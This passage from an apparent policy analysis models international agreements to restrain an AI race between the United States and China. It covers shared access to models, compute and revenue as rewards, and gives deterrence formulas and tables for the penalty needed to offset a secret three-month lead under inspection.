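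Patell and Guest find that the United States would have the most difficulty demonstrating restraint when rivals are certain that it alone will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival would fight a preventive war only if it saw more than a 40% chance that the United States would threaten its survival. If the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that the United States would get one if so, it sees at most a 35% chance of such a threat. It would then not fight, even if it assumed the worst about American intentions. If it becomes certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States must persuade it that the chance of aggression is no more than 40%. Promises of restraint may therefore work best early, before rivals believe that the race has been decided.

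### Sharing the benefits with those who stay in

Governments can also reward compliance with access to models, compute or revenue. In the RAND model, a promise to share these makes restraint easier because a country that comes second loses less. It can also help enforce an agreement if a country that breaks the rules loses its share.

Access to models is easy to provide and withdraw. The leader can therefore credibly threaten to cut off a follower that breaks the agreement, but a follower has little assurance that it will keep access if it complies. The June order on Anthropic's models cut off foreign users who had broken no agreement. A follower would want an independent body, not the leader's government, to decide when access ends. The leader would worry that followers could use their access to distill its models.

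Compute might be a better reward. The leader could reserve part of a data centre in a neutral country for the follower, and the host country would cut off access only after inspectors confirmed a breach. A fund that paid out a share of AI revenue would be even easier to run, but money may matter less to China than advanced technology.

These rewards give the follower a much stronger reason to comply than they give the leader. If the United States provides the models and chips, it loses nothing by ceasing to provide them, so it needs another reason to comply. Holding chips abroad, as Patell and Guest propose, could provide one. The same neutral data centre could hold chips that the United States would forfeit if it broke the agreement and compute that China would lose if China did.

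A 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea shows how an agreement that rewards restraint can fail. The United States offered two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. Work on the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. An AI agreement would also need to deliver its benefits on time and cover more than one route to the capabilities it restricts.

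### What would offset a three-month secret lead

In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty for breaking a promise works if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, assuming the violator always incurs the penalty. If the violator might not be caught, the penalty must be larger.

Let G be the gain from a secret lead, d the chance that others detect the breach, and L the violator's total loss if they do, including both penalties and the benefits it forfeits. If the violator keeps its lead after being caught, cheating does not pay as long as

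L ≥ G / d.

If detection comes early enough to cancel the lead, a smaller loss is enough:

L ≥ G × (1 − d) / d.

Suppose a three-month lead is worth $30 billion, an invented figure. The table's two lower chances of detection come from the earlier example of monthly inspections. In that example, inspectors had a 9% chance of visiting a site before a forbidden run ended if the site had 10,000 chips, and a 62% chance if it had 1,000.

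| Chance of detection | Loss needed if detection cancels the lead | Loss needed if the violator keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $303 billion | $333 billion |
| 62% | $18 billion | $48 billion |
| 90% | $3 billion | $33 billion |

A violator might keep its lead, even if caught, by copying the finished model elsewhere. At a 62% chance of detection, the loss from being caught would then have to be $48 billion to deter it. Permanently losing a benefit of $4.8 billion a year would amount to that much for a violator that discounted the future at 10% a year. If the violator expected the agreement to last only two more years, the benefit would have to be about $28 billion a year. Shared benefits are therefore a poor incentive for a government that expects the agreement to collapse soon.

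If the chip licences were cancelled, China would lose only what the chips were worth to it above their price, because it would keep the money it would have spent on them. At the 2025 price of an H100, the 879,000 approved chips would sell for about $27 billion. If the chips were worth 20% more than that to China, it would lose about $5.5 billion, far less than $48 billion.

A state considering a violation will also weigh whether its partners would impose the penalty. If it thinks they would do so only half the time, the penalty must be twice as large to deter it equally. Withholding a payment is a believable threat because it saves the payer money. Embargoes and sabotage are less believable because an embargo hurts the exporter's own companies and sabotage could start a war.

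Very large penalties create another problem, because inspectors might accuse a country that has kept its word. If the chance of a false accusation is f, complying carries an expected cost of f × L, and the condition becomes

L ≥ G / (d − f)

when the violator keeps its lead. With a 5% chance of a false accusation, the necessary loss rises from $48 billion to $53 billion if inspectors catch 62% of breaches. If they catch only 9%, it rises from $333 billion to $750 billion. A country that kept every promise would then face an expected loss of $37.5 billion from false accusations, more than a cheater would gain from the secret lead. It would probably refuse to join.

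The $30 billion figure is plausible only if a three-month lead brings mainly commercial gains. If three months were enough to achieve military dominance, the gain would be far larger, and the violator might be strong enough to ignore any penalty. An agreement could then work only by stopping the run before it finished, or by capping capability low enough that a three-month lead would not be decisive.
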